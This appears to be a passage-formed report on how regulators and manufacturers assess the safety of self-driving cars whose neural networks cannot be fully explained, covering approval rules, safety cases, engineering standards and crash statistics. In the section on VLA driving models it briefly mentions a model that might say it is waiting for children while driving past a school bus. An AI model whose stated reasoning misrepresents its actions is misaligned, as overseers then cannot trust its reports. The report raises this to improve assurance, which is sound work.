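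Such an audit can establish whether someone at the company is responsible for looking for pedestrians that the network fails to detect, but not whether the network actually misses any. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues, correctly, that rules about process set no minimum for safety performance and depend heavily on the judgement of the people involved. But the Tempe crash suggests that process still matters, since the NTSB counted Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the factors that contributed to Elaine Herzberg's death.

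The tests take place in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads. Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because no company can stage enough dangerous situations with real people, so the rules require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. In some cases the requirements cover the qualifications of individual staff, a level of detail the Alliance calls extremely prescriptive. There is good reason to be strict, however, because a simulator and a driving model could share a blind spot, for example if both derive from one foundation model, and the car would then pass its simulated tests but fail on the road.

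How much testing is enough remains largely a matter of judgement. In proposed guidance for paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission said the tests should cover the operating environment, the skills the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. None of these is enough alone. For tests of the car's fallback response, the Commission proposed removing the guidance's references to statistical methods and encouraging the manufacturer to justify the number and choice of scenarios.

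The authority can also run confirmatory tests under paragraph 8.3.3.1, choosing scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it. These tests are especially useful for an opaque system because an outside assessor may think of situations that the maker did not.

The safety case brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The US law firm Sidley contrasts this approach with a single fixed performance threshold in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A safety case lets a manufacturer use whatever evidence suits its design, but the authority has to be able to recognise a weak argument. In September 2026 the UK pointed out that some requirements in chapters 6 and 7 of the Regulation have no specific assessment provision in chapter 8, and that some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement.

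Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must collect and analyse safety data and report to the authorities, which is known as in-service monitoring. Each car must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information. Reportable events include injuries that need medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance complains that these could include an injury treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, or a minor sensor fault that leaves a car needing a tow. It wants thresholds like those the US uses. Broad reporting costs money and produces many trivial reports, but if engineers cannot find a weakness by reading the network, a run of minor incidents may be their first sign of it. The case for collecting such reports is therefore stronger than it is for an ordinary mechanical part.

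Regulators would also like warnings that come before anyone gets hurt. A European Commission paper from October 2026 describes a test of possible warning signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study of human drivers. The researchers measured how well each sign separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832. An authority could track both measures without knowing anything about the network. But the results come from human drivers, and a network may fail in other ways. For example, a car that does not detect a pedestrian may still be keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, so measuring that distance would not reveal the problem.

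### How close the UN rules come to requiring an explanation

The closest thing to a duty to explain applies to crashes during testing. In spring 2026 SAE, the engineers' association that defines the levels of automation, proposed guidance on the ban on causing collisions. If the ADS is involved in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and explain the collision. If the ADS helped cause the crash, the manufacturer would also have to show, before approval, how it had dealt with the factors responsible. In-service monitoring would cover collisions after release. The guidance is meant to clarify the rules without adding obligations, and WP.29 may adopt the full guidance document in March 2027.

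Uber could have met such a requirement from its logs. With an end-to-end model, the engineers might rerun the recording with the pedestrian in lighter clothing and find that the car now yields. They could then retrain the network and show that it yields to people in dark clothing too. This would explain the crash, probably usefully, but not why the network was sensitive to clothing. Whether it would meet the requirement therefore depends on how deep an analysis the authority expects.

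Japan raised this problem in October 2026, in a paper on end-to-end systems that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. According to the paper, these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on detailed maps. Japan's concerns about their "black-box nature" are that people can see little of how they reach decisions, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the issues, discuss them along with possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then consider amendments. This suggests the current text has no requirements specific to these systems. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

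The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals, which must be "performance based and technology neutral". This makes it awkward to write a rule only for end-to-end models, since that would single out one design. But the group could require every manufacturer to be able to find the cause of a serious failure, whatever the car's design. This rule would be neutral in form, though much harder to meet for a manufacturer that uses a single undivided network.

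The Netherlands has suggested a different approach, in which companies would add an AI management system to the systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would check how a company handles training data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the models in use. They would not have to run special tests for each AI product or grant a new approval each time a company updates its model. That would suit companies that retrain often, but the rules would deal even less directly with the model itself, since a company can document every change to its training data without knowing how those changes affected the network.

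### Why regulators avoid rules about the technology

Trade is part of the case for neutrality. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the automotive safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomes a neutral approach with uniform requirements, and says the rules will help prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. The AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. If regulators specified an architecture, they would have to rewrite the rules whenever engineers found a better one.

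Rules about architecture would also be hard to draft, because the label "end-to-end" fits both Tesla's single network and Waymo's partly readable design. A rule that used the label would treat the two designs alike, and a company could perhaps escape it by adding a readable output that had little effect on the car's chosen path. Performance requirements avoid both problems.

Neutral rules, however, demand the same evidence from both makers even though one system is harder to check. An assessor could have spotted the flaw in Uber's crosswalk rule by reading it, even if the car had passed every test. A learned network can't be checked this way, so the same test results leave more uncertainty about situations that nobody tested. Under the safety case, the assessor can account for this difference by asking for more testing where less of the system is readable, but that depends on the assessor.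 *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology, which seems about right.

### Europe limits, tests and watches

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which resemble the later UN rules. According to the regulation's recitals, they cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the traffic scenarios for assessment, the validity of simulation results, and the data that manufacturers must report once the vehicles are in use.

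Until 2026 a manufacturer could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year in the EU under this scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect in March 2026, begins to lift this limit, but only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its user. The limit still applies to robotaxis.

The new parking rules show in detail what the EU accepts in place of an explanation. The car may not exceed 30 km/h. Its manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, in the middle of a parking space and near the top of a downward ramp. They check that the car stops, then drives on once the way is clear. In other tests, an object crosses the car's path or moves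 towards it. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require further scenarios.

None of these tests requires anyone to look inside the model. This is reasonable at walking or cycling speeds in a car park with a limited layout, because the tests can cover a good share of what the car will meet. The definition of the smallest relevant object is a weak point, because it is based on what the system can detect rather than on who might be there. A toddler who has wandered off may be smaller than the test object. The rules separately require the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so the manufacturer could not use its own definition to excuse hitting the child, but the standard tests might not reveal the danger beforehand.

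Together, the European rules govern systems that nobody can fully explain in three ways. They restrict where the system may drive. They require tests of how the whole vehicle behaves in scenarios, without trying to verify the model inside it. They also move part of the testing into deployment, where in-use reports supply evidence that was not available before approval. Members of the public in effect become test subjects, which fits the title of Eriksson's study of these rules, *A Laboratory on the Road*.

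That description is fair if approval rests on incomplete evidence and the authority relies on real traffic to complete it. Medicines regulators also monitor drugs after approving them, but patients can usually refuse a drug, while pedestrians cannot choose which cars they meet. In the EU's defence, testing beforehand could not reproduce all of ordinary traffic, and the 1,500-vehicle limit keeps the number of people exposed fairly small. Lifting that limit is therefore an important decision, and it is easier to justify for slow cars in car parks than for robotaxis in city traffic.

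### Britain makes a company answer for the driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets nearly the same standard as the UN rules. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim matters because a car could drive as well as a careful person and still make the roads more dangerous, for example if people used it instead of taking the train. The government published draft principles in June 2026.

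The Act also makes a company, the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company commits a criminal offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should supply. This gives it a strong incentive to disclose what it knows, but does not produce an explanation if its engineers do not know why the network failed to yield. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame, and they would face the same difficulty.

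### The United States checks afterwards, and China sets a binding standard

The United States uses self-certification instead of type approval. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. NHTSA's audit of Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, is one such check. NHTSA has also examined how 81 of the standards could apply to unusual vehicle designs. The standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, so a car can meet them all without anyone having tested whether it yields to pedestrians.

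Federal law makes it hard to add the UN approach to this system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that federal standards must be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can check for themselves whether they comply. It doubts that the "competent and careful driver" benchmark meets this condition, or that a federal standard could include traffic laws that differ from state to state and often call for judgement. The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR, and suggested that the GTR's rules on documents and reporting might fit better in an ordinary regulation than in a safety standard.

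For now, NHTSA learns about automated driving mainly from mandatory crash reports, which Waymo also uses to compare its cars with human drivers. According to an NHTSA notice, the agency has asked to renew this reporting for three years, with changes that reduce the burden on companies and focus on the information most critical to safety. The reports can reveal a pattern of failures, but only after the failures have happened.

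NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems and data monitoring, but none is specifically about explaining a model's decisions.

China has chosen a binding national standard, GB 44721:2026, which was published on 30 July 2026 and covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If a Level 3 system asks its user to take over and the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop, and must be able to change lanes to do so. China's representative said during the UN talks that the standard builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs'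 *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The added detail should make compliance easier to check, although developers can also train their systems more easily for specific tests.

### Whether anyone has a right to an explanation

Very little of the EU's AI Act applies directly to cars. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI in products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on approving motor vehicles, from most of its provisions. Under Articles 107 and 109, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules. One of these requirements is that the people who deploy a system must be able to interpret its output. This requirement could eventually apply to self-driving cars, but only through new vehicle legislation, and the Commission could decide that a readable list of detected objects was enough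 to meet it.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relied on a high-risk system from a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring. Driving a car is not on the list, and Article 86 expressly excludes the safety components for managing road traffic that are. Data protection law gives people a separate right to information about the logic behind some automated decisions. That right covers significant decisions based on personal data, and is a poor fit for a car's choice of path.

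A pedestrian injured by a self-driving car in Europe will therefore probably have to seek an explanation through the courts. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, but the pedestrian can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume that the car was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption. The directive gives the pedestrian no right to learn why the car failed to yield, but a manufacturer that cannot explain the failure may find it harder to defend itself.

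## How does a manufacturer argue that the system is safe to release?

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this car stops for stopped school buses". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. Stopping for 500 simulated buses supports a claim about real streets only if the simulated buses look and behave enough like real ones. That condition is an assumption, which a careful author writes down and, where possible, turns into a claim with its own evidence.

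A defeater, in safety engineering, is a reason to doubt any part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a recording of the car driving past a bus with its red lights flashing would rebut the claim that the car stops for such buses. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If all 500 simulated buses were the same model, the car might still stop for every bus, but the tests would give much less reason to believe it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its team has either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt.

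Safety cases are older than learned driving models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety cases in fields such as aerospace and nuclear power relied on predictability. Engineers built a system to a specification, so they could divide a claim about the whole into claims about parts they understood. With a large AI model, developers discover much of the behaviour only after training. Some of the difficulties the paper lists are milder for cars. For instance, an outside supplier may update a company's language model without notice, but a carmaker can decide which version of its driving model to install. Carmakers still face the full difficulty of arguing that a system is safe when they can't divide it into parts they understand.

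### One branch: the car stops for school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. Oncoming drivers must stop too, though many states exempt them on divided roads. Waymo's cars have broken this rule, so it is a realistic example.

"The car stops for school buses" is too vague to test. A better claim is that a particular software release, anywhere in its ODD, stops before passing a school bus whenever the law requires it, and stays stopped until it may legally proceed. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) call this refinement concretion. The next step, decomposition, breaks the claim into smaller ones and needs a supporting claim that together they cover the original. The table gives one possible decomposition.

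| Claim | Evidence from readable code | Evidence for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement matches the law in each state | The written requirement | The same written requirement |
| The car recognises a school bus and its signals | The rules that define them | Tests on labelled recordings, and a count of the conditions these cover |
| The car stops once it has recognised them | The instruction to stop | Simulated and track tests, including reruns with the signals erased |
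| The car stays stopped | The condition for moving off | Longer tests, with other cars passing and children crossing |
| A remote assistant cannot wrongly send it past | The order of priority in the code | Tests with mistaken instructions, or a fixed block outside the model |
| The brakes and cameras work, or the car detects that they do not | Circuit diagrams, code and failure rates | Mostly the same |
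| A software update does not undo any of this | A comparison of old and new code | A repeat of the tests on the new release |

The recognition claim was the first to stop resting on readable rules, because modular cars already used neural networks to detect objects. The evidence for it now depends on data coverage. A flashing light is dark for part of each cycle, so the recordings must be sequences rather than single images. If the engineers distinguish four bus types, three levels of daylight, wet and dry weather, three directions of approach, and whether anything hides the stop arm, there are 144 combinations. A set of 500 recordings would average between three and four per combination. But real recordings cluster in common conditions, so many combinations would have none.

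*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that two of the main standards, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, provide for defining coverage criteria and measuring coverage. However, engineers choose the categories, so even full coverage does not rule out that the network is sensitive to something they did not list, such as an unusual shade of yellow.

The claim that the car stops is even harder to support. An instruction to stop applies to every bus that meets its conditions, but a test directly shows only what happened in that test. A car that failed to stop for one bus in a hundred would have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 300 of 300 independent tests. It could also pass for the wrong reason, such as by stopping behind another car that had stopped for the bus. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the test and erasing first the other car and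 then the bus's signals.

The design also affects how a manufacturer can divide its safety claims. Waymo's system produces a list of objects that engineers can read, so they can test whether it recognizes an object separately from whether it stops for one. With a single undivided network, they may have to test the two together.

Some of these tests have a clear pass mark, such as whether the car stopped before the bus, but others don't, such as whether it left children enough room to cross. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) makes a similar distinction for legal requirements. If the rules give a measure and a reference value, the manufacturer can report passes and failures. For softer requirements, it has to show how the system responds in relevant scenarios and use quantified evidence to argue that the response is good enough.

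If the company still has too little evidence, it can limit where the car drives. For example, it might keep its cars off school bus routes at pick-up times until it has enough recordings from dark winter mornings. The limit can be written in readable code, so a reviewer can check it without understanding the neural network. But the cars could still meet school buses elsewhere or at other times, because buses take detours and carry children to sports matches in the evening.

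Updates weaken the safety argument. With hand-written code, engineers could show that a change to lane keeping left the school bus instructions untouched. Retraining can alter numbers throughout a network, so an improvement in lane keeping might make the car worse at stopping for school buses. Engineers have to repeat the tests on the new release because the old results are only a guide to how it will behave.

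### What the standards add

Five engineering standards shape most of this work. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken camera cable or a corrupted memory chip. One part of it, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, limits its scope to hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" and excludes the system's nominal performance. If a network misses a school bus because its training data contained nothing similar, the computer may have no fault.

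ISO 26262 also rates hazards partly by their controllability, which is how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Those people usually include a driver, but a robotaxi has none. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes additional measures, including how well other road users can anticipate the car's movements. This is a sensible addition for a car that nobody inside can control, although some road users, such as a child stepping off a bus, may not be able to anticipate much.

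ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a fault, because the system's specification or performance was insufficient. It would therefore cover the missed school bus. Its scope also includes foreseeable misuse and mistakes by remote assistants that affect the car's decisions. Learned models pose a difficulty because nobody has written a full specification of what a school bus looks like. Training examples largely take the place of that specification, and gaps in them are hard to see.

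ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both of these standards to AI. It adds a life cycle for datasets, a model of how errors arise in AI systems, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument while the cars are in use. Engineers working to ISO 26262 are used to specifying and testing software unit by unit, but a neural network has no obvious units, so one annex discusses which parts of a network count as software units.

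ISO/PAS 8800 states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk cannot be given, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly. It instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument, so a manufacturer has no figure for how many recorded buses are enough. The document also does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. An ISO project on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles began only in June 2026.

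ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), or ISO/TS 5083, covers the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It describes a layered safety case and has manufacturers define their own criteria for acceptable risk. It also covers matters outside the car, such as how a robotaxi service is organised and instructions for emergency crews. Annex B applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. The specification exempts systems that were already in operation or development when it was published in April 2025, which probably include most robotaxis now on the road.

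UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets out how to build and evaluate a safety case, the argument that a vehicle is safe. It assumes that no human supervises the vehicle. The third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Because UL 4600 does not prescribe a design, it is easier to apply to learned models than ISO 26262 is. For the same reason, two manufacturers can both follow it and present evidence of very different strength.

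Four of the five are under revision or due for it.

| Standard | Current edition | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 began on 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Study of a working draft began on 3 July |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Marked for revision |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | Marked for revision |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Listed as the latest edition in June |

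### How Waymo reaches one decision from twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo uses to judge whether a release is ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it releases a safety-relevant software update, expands into new areas or introduces a new vehicle.

Six of the criteria concern how the car drives. In collision avoidance tests, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start, and compares the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. It also predicts the car's collision rate per million miles, by severity, and compares it with the rate for human drivers. The other four cover improper stops and strandings, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injury.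 For the last, Waymo considers how often it still finds new kinds of dangerous situation, which gives some indication of how many remain unknown.

The remaining six criteria concern the company's work to find and control risks: hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, assessment of bugs, management of unresolved risks, and monitoring of the cars in service. The criterion for bugs includes investigating their root causes, which is the closest any of the twelve comes to requiring an explanation. Like the UN rules, the criteria apply to any technical design.

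Waymo needs more than collision figures, because a car can pass a stopped school bus many times without hitting anyone if no child is crossing. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes scoring simulated scenarios by collisions and serious injuries, and such a score would record no failure in these cases. The criterion for traffic rules should catch the problem, because it has Waymo turn each rule into testable requirements and measure how often the car complies. Waymo also needs the criterion for improper stops, since a car could pass every school bus test by stopping for any large yellow vehicle.

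Waymo combines the results through what Favarò and colleagues call "qualitative aggregation", rather than adding them into a single score. They say that a full numerical total of risks from such different sources is not currently achievable. Staff responsible for each criterion report against targets set beforehand, and senior staff weigh the reports together. No criterion automatically outweighs the others, and no formal rule stops a release for failing a particular one. A single event can still block a release, and this has happened.

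The decision also covers how to release the software. Waymo can exclude driving in dense fog, update a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage or allow more driving in some cities than in others. If the school bus evidence were strong for one city and weak for another, Waymo could release the software only in the first. This is an advantage over a plain pass or fail because Waymo can expose fewer people to the software when the evidence is weaker.

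Judgement is hard to avoid here, because there is no obvious way to weigh passing a stopped school bus against stranding a car on a motorway. But without a fixed minimum for each criterion, an excellent collision record could outweigh poor results with school buses. Outsiders can't tell whether that has happened, because the paper lists the criteria Waymo considers but not how well the car has to do on them. According to the paper, industry and regulators will need to agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks.

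### Safety cases for newer driving models

Driving VLAs add a new hazard, because a passenger may be able to tell the car to do something dangerous. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives by camera and responds to instructions. For each of nine driving situations, including overtaking and reversing, they worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause. Unusually for a hazard analysis, they also listed safe instructions and their expected results, because the car must still follow safe instructions to reach its destination.

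From this they derived two patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument with blanks for the details of a particular car. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts suitable ones. If a passenger tells the car to overtake a stopped school bus, the first pattern applies. Once the bus has turned off its signals and pulled in, the second might apply to the same instruction.

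The evidence for rejection has to come from the car's path, because a model might write that it is waiting for the children and then drive past the bus. The SimLingo case is also limited to the CARLA simulator, and the researchers leave ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicting sensor inputs and explainability to later work. Their patterns help an engineer decide what to prove, but proof that the system is safe on a real road would still have to come from elsewhere.

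Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, applied Assurance 2.0, a method that makes defeaters an explicit part of the safety case, to a whole end-to-end system, Wayve's AV2.0. They divided the vehicle's development into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to updating cars in service. For each stage, they made claims about the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation involved, and about how to measure each of these. A full case would have at least 150 parts.

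The argument's size is meant to prevent gaps, but most of the evidence in the three parts the researchers describe is about the development process, including requirements documents, audit reports and test managers' CVs. An experienced test manager makes good tests more likely, but a CV does not show that the car drives safely. The researchers acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and want to add numerical ones.

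### Can a manufacturer argue fairly against its own car?

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, recognises confirmation bias as a natural concern, because the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. In the procedure that Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues propose, the engineer takes each of the lowest-level claims and searches the system's documents for suitable evidence. The procedure has no separate step for finding evidence against the claim, so an honest and conscientious team could follow it and still not run a test that the car would fail.

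Independent review is the usual remedy. Waymo's safety case comes from a team led by certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluations it describes. The people who run those evaluations check the description, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. This should catch errors that the evaluators have stopped noticing, but all these reviewers work inside the company and have some interest in its success. Outside reviewers have less reason to favour the car, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that they usually take part only periodically, and mostly near the end, when changing a design is presumably expensive.

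Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the case to document the search for defeaters from the start. They also propose a countercase, which argues for the opposite of the main claim. In the school bus example, a separate team would try to show that the car will drive past the bus, and might test it in low sun, with the bus half hidden by a lorry, or with a stop arm that has failed to extend. If the team makes a serious attempt and finds no failures, that is much better evidence than another hundred ordinary tests.

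The search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the safety argument, can become a formality. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search is open to confirmation bias and depends on the reviewers' expertise. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, add that poor records make it possible to game an audit. After reviewing 46 papers, they designed a standard card for each defeater that records what the doubt is, who raised it, when, where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it.

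A card for the school bus might record that few of the test recordings were made before sunrise. It would list the recognition claim as the one affected and a ban on early-morning school routes as the remedy, and it would require a new review before the service expands to a city with darker winters. The card would also keep any arguments the team rejected, so an auditor could check whether the team had dismissed a doubt too easily. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet run a user study, so it is unknown whether reviewers who use them find more problems.

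The remaining reply to the objection is to let events on the road reopen the case. UL 4600 uses the term safety performance indicator for a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) concerns a way to update confidence in an argument while a system is running. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In its usual form, after *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations, these are:

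belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After the car stops correctly for 98 buses without a failure, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. If it then fails to stop for five of the next 100 buses, uncertainty falls to 0.01 because there is more evidence, but disbelief rises from 0 to 0.025. A company that had set its threshold for disbelief at 0.01 would have to reopen the safety case, even though belief had fallen only to 0.965.

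This is the best protection against selective evidence, because the manufacturer does not choose which buses its cars meet. But the count must not depend on the driving model. If the network fails to recognise a bus, the car's log may not record the bus, and the failure will be missing from the figures. The company needs another source of data, such as a separate program that searches the recordings, complaints from the public, or the cameras that some school districts mount on their buses. Gohar and colleagues also note that automatic monitoring depends on triggers chosen in advance and can miss changes in circumstances, such as a district buying buses with a new kind of light.

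These indicators also work only once the cars are on the road, and each failure they count means a car drove past a bus while children might have been crossing. Before release, the company still depends on how hard its staff and outside reviewers have tried to prove the claim wrong.

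## How much driving is needed to show that the system is safe?

A manufacturer that cannot explain its driving model's decisions can still assess the car's safety from its driving record. This requires only the distance driven, the harm that occurred and the conditions at the time. The evidence gets stronger as the distance grows, and a very large distance is needed to assess the risk of the worst outcomes.

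### What a clean record proves

A fleet that drives *n* miles without injuring anyone could still have a true injury rate above zero. A fleet that injures someone once every ten million miles on average, for example, will usually drive its first million without doing so. But a clean record is evidence against any rate high enough to make *n* miles without an injury implausible.

If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is

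P(none) = e^(−λn)

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for λ gives the highest rate that remains:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper limit, not an estimate, so a perfect fleet and a decent one have the same limit after the same number of miles without an incident.

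Tesla's robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles with no employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). The totals for the six cities add up to 3.11 million. Tesla's safety report of October 2026 counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit over those miles. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the injury rate of 3/3.11, or about 0.96 per million miles.

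Tesla also estimated how many collisions human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column below shows the chance that a fleet driving no better than those humans would still have recorded no collisions, calculated as e raised to the negative of Tesla's estimate.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with injury | 9.1 | 0.01% |
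| Collision with airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

On these figures, the injury result is strong evidence for such a small mileage, because even its upper limit is a third of the human rate of 2.9 per million miles. The pedestrian result is very weak evidence, because ordinary drivers would more likely than not have achieved it too.

The injury result also depends on which collisions Tesla counts. Its figure includes only those in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes one that Tesla left out, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital. If that collision is counted, the calculation uses the probability of one or fewer events instead of none, e^(−λn)(1 + λn), and the limit becomes 4.74/*n*, or 1.5 per million miles. That is still about half the human rate, if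 Tesla's human figure covers the same kinds of collision.

The 3.11 million miles also exclude those driven with a safety monitor on board, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). CBS News reported that two robotaxi crashes in July and October 2025, before the nine-month period began, had caused minor injuries. Leaving out supervised miles is defensible, since a monitor may prevent crashes or cause them, but the clean record therefore covers only part of the robotaxis' history. Outsiders cannot easily check the crash count, because Tesla may withhold the descriptions in its federal reports as confidential business information, according to Fortune (2026).

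In December 2026 Tesla announced that it had passed 10 million autonomous miles. UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles* notes that the company did not say whether these include supervised rides or testing. Nobody can use the figure in the formula until Tesla clarifies this.

### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo has driven far enough to measure its crash rates rather than only estimate an upper limit for them. Its latest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists.

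Waymo applies the same methods to its running comparison, which covers 271.3 million miles. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

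The interval is the range of true reductions that fit the crash count reasonably well. It is wider for serious crashes because there were only three. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly. That makes little difference here because people drive billions of miles in the same cities, so chance hardly affects their average.

Chance is a smaller worry than whether Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes are comparable. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. For its own crashes, Waymo uses the reports it must file with the federal government, and it counts an injury to anyone involved,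 whoever was at fault.

Police don't learn of many crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The airbag comparison doesn't use this correction and still shows an 82% reduction, so the correction cannot account for much of Waymo's advantage.

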